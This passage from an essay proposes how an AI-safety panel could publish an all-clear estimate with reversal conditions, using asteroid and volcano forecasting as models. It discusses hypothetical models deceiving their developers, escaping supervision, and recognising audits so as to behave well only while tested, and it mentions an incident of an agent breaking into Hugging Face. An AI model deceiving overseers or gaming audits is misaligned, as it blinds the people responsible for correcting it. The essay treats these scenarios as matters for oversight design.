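The conditions for suspending the estimate should be easy to meet. Ardid and colleagues found that acting on eruption forecasts at Whakaari would have cut costs by more than 30% over 12 years, even at a deliberately cautious threshold that produced more false alarms than the best threshold. The panel should also be willing to act before anyone is hurt.

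Nobody on the panel should gain or lose money from its answer, which would exclude employees of AI companies and probably researchers whose grants depend on the danger. That might leave few people who understand the subject. Asteroid experts also have a financial interest, since a frightening asteroid helps their budgets, but three centres make separate calculations and publish them. If an AI company, a government institute and a group of academics likewise published separate estimates, the public could at least see how far they disagreed.

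Decisions about jobs and budgets should be made later, by other people. NASA had already reserved time on the James Webb Space Telescope to observe the asteroid 2024 YR4, and kept the booking after the danger to Earth had gone. Those observations helped to show that the asteroid might hit the Moon, and in June 2025 NASA put the chance at 4.3%. The all-clear had covered only Earth, so it remained true. An AI panel could similarly ask funders to guarantee money for monitoring for several years, whatever risk the panel announced. The guarantee needn't protect every job, and if good news makes some speculative research pointless, as Garriga-Alonso believes, funders should be free to stop paying for it.

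### Would it survive a more dangerous model?

Suppose the listed models are safe, but a more capable successor starts deceiving its developers. The statement doesn't cover the successor, so the panel was right about the models it assessed, and a reasonable listener should trust its next warning more. The public may miss that distinction, but the panel could point to the limits it published before the deception began.

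A narrow scope alone would be little use, however, because the panel could be accurate about old models and say nothing as a dangerous new one arrived. The reversal conditions therefore cover successors as well. If a panel had issued this statement in the spring of 2026, it would have had to respond within a week of OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, provided that a listed model or a successor was responsible. That condition is easy to write after the event. A real panel would probably miss some of the signs that later turned out to matter, so it needs to be free to suspend its estimate for reasons it hadn't thought of.

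The conditions work only if someone sees the misconduct. A developer might first use a dangerous model inside the company, where outsiders can't watch it, and a model that had escaped supervision might leave no evidence. Loss of access therefore has to count as a reason to suspend the all-clear, since a company could otherwise keep it in place by refusing to look for misconduct.

Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and an audit that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Of the 820 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or 1.2%. If half of the dangerous models recognise the audit and behave well until it is over, 55 dangerous models pass, and the share rises to 6.4%. If all of them recognise it, the share is 11%, slightly higher than the 10% before the audit, because some safe models fail and no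 dangerous ones do.

A panel that relied on audits could become more confident as models became better at passing them. It would need to compare a model's behaviour in audits with its behaviour in ordinary use, and check its written reasoning for signs that it had detected a possible test. If a model could detect every test and hide that it had, these checks would not work and the panel could not support the illustrated statement. The panel could then honestly say only that it had found no danger, which is much weaker than saying the danger is low.

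### Objections

Caveats disappear in news reports. That happened to Southwood's warning about BSE, and at Mammoth Lakes in 1984 residents mistook a limited statement for a complete reversal. Coverage of the asteroid 2024 YR4 was better, but a newspaper redrew an amateur's fairly accurate map of where it might strike to include countries that weren't at risk, and other papers copied the mistake. The best defence is to put the limit in the headline. "These six models look safe until June" is harder to misreport than "alignment is easy, subject to the conditions below". But a politician who wants to cancel a rule can still quote only the encouraging half.

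People can also move the thresholds. When USGS headquarters changed its warning levels during a lobbying campaign, even some of its own scientists were suspicious of its reasons. Astronomers attracted less suspicion when they reworded the Torino scale, probably because they left the calculations alone and consulted colleagues worldwide for nearly a year. An AI panel that wanted to change its conditions could publish results under both the old and new ones for a while, so anyone could see whether the change altered the answer.

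Fixed thresholds can be wrong too. In January 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 met the agreed guidelines for starting to plan a space mission to deflect it. The space agencies decided to wait for more observations, and within a month the asteroid no longer needed deflecting. Hill and colleagues also insist that their criteria are only guidelines and that judgement will always play a part. The illustrated statement is meant to allow for this. It requires the panel to suspend its estimate and explain itself, but leaves the conclusion to the panel. The panel could still make excuses, but it would have to make them in public and by a deadline.

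Finally, nobody can speak for all AI safety researchers. The asteroid network has United Nations endorsement and the USGS is a government agency, but an AI panel would speak only for its members. Hubinger could reject its all-clear the same day, which would confuse some listeners. But an official voice has risks too. Marsden's mistake spread worldwide because he published it in the International Astronomical Union's official bulletin, and his colleagues couldn't make him correct it there. A panel that published its members' disagreements would sound less authoritative, but if the all-clear proved wrong, the dissenters could point to a record of their objections.
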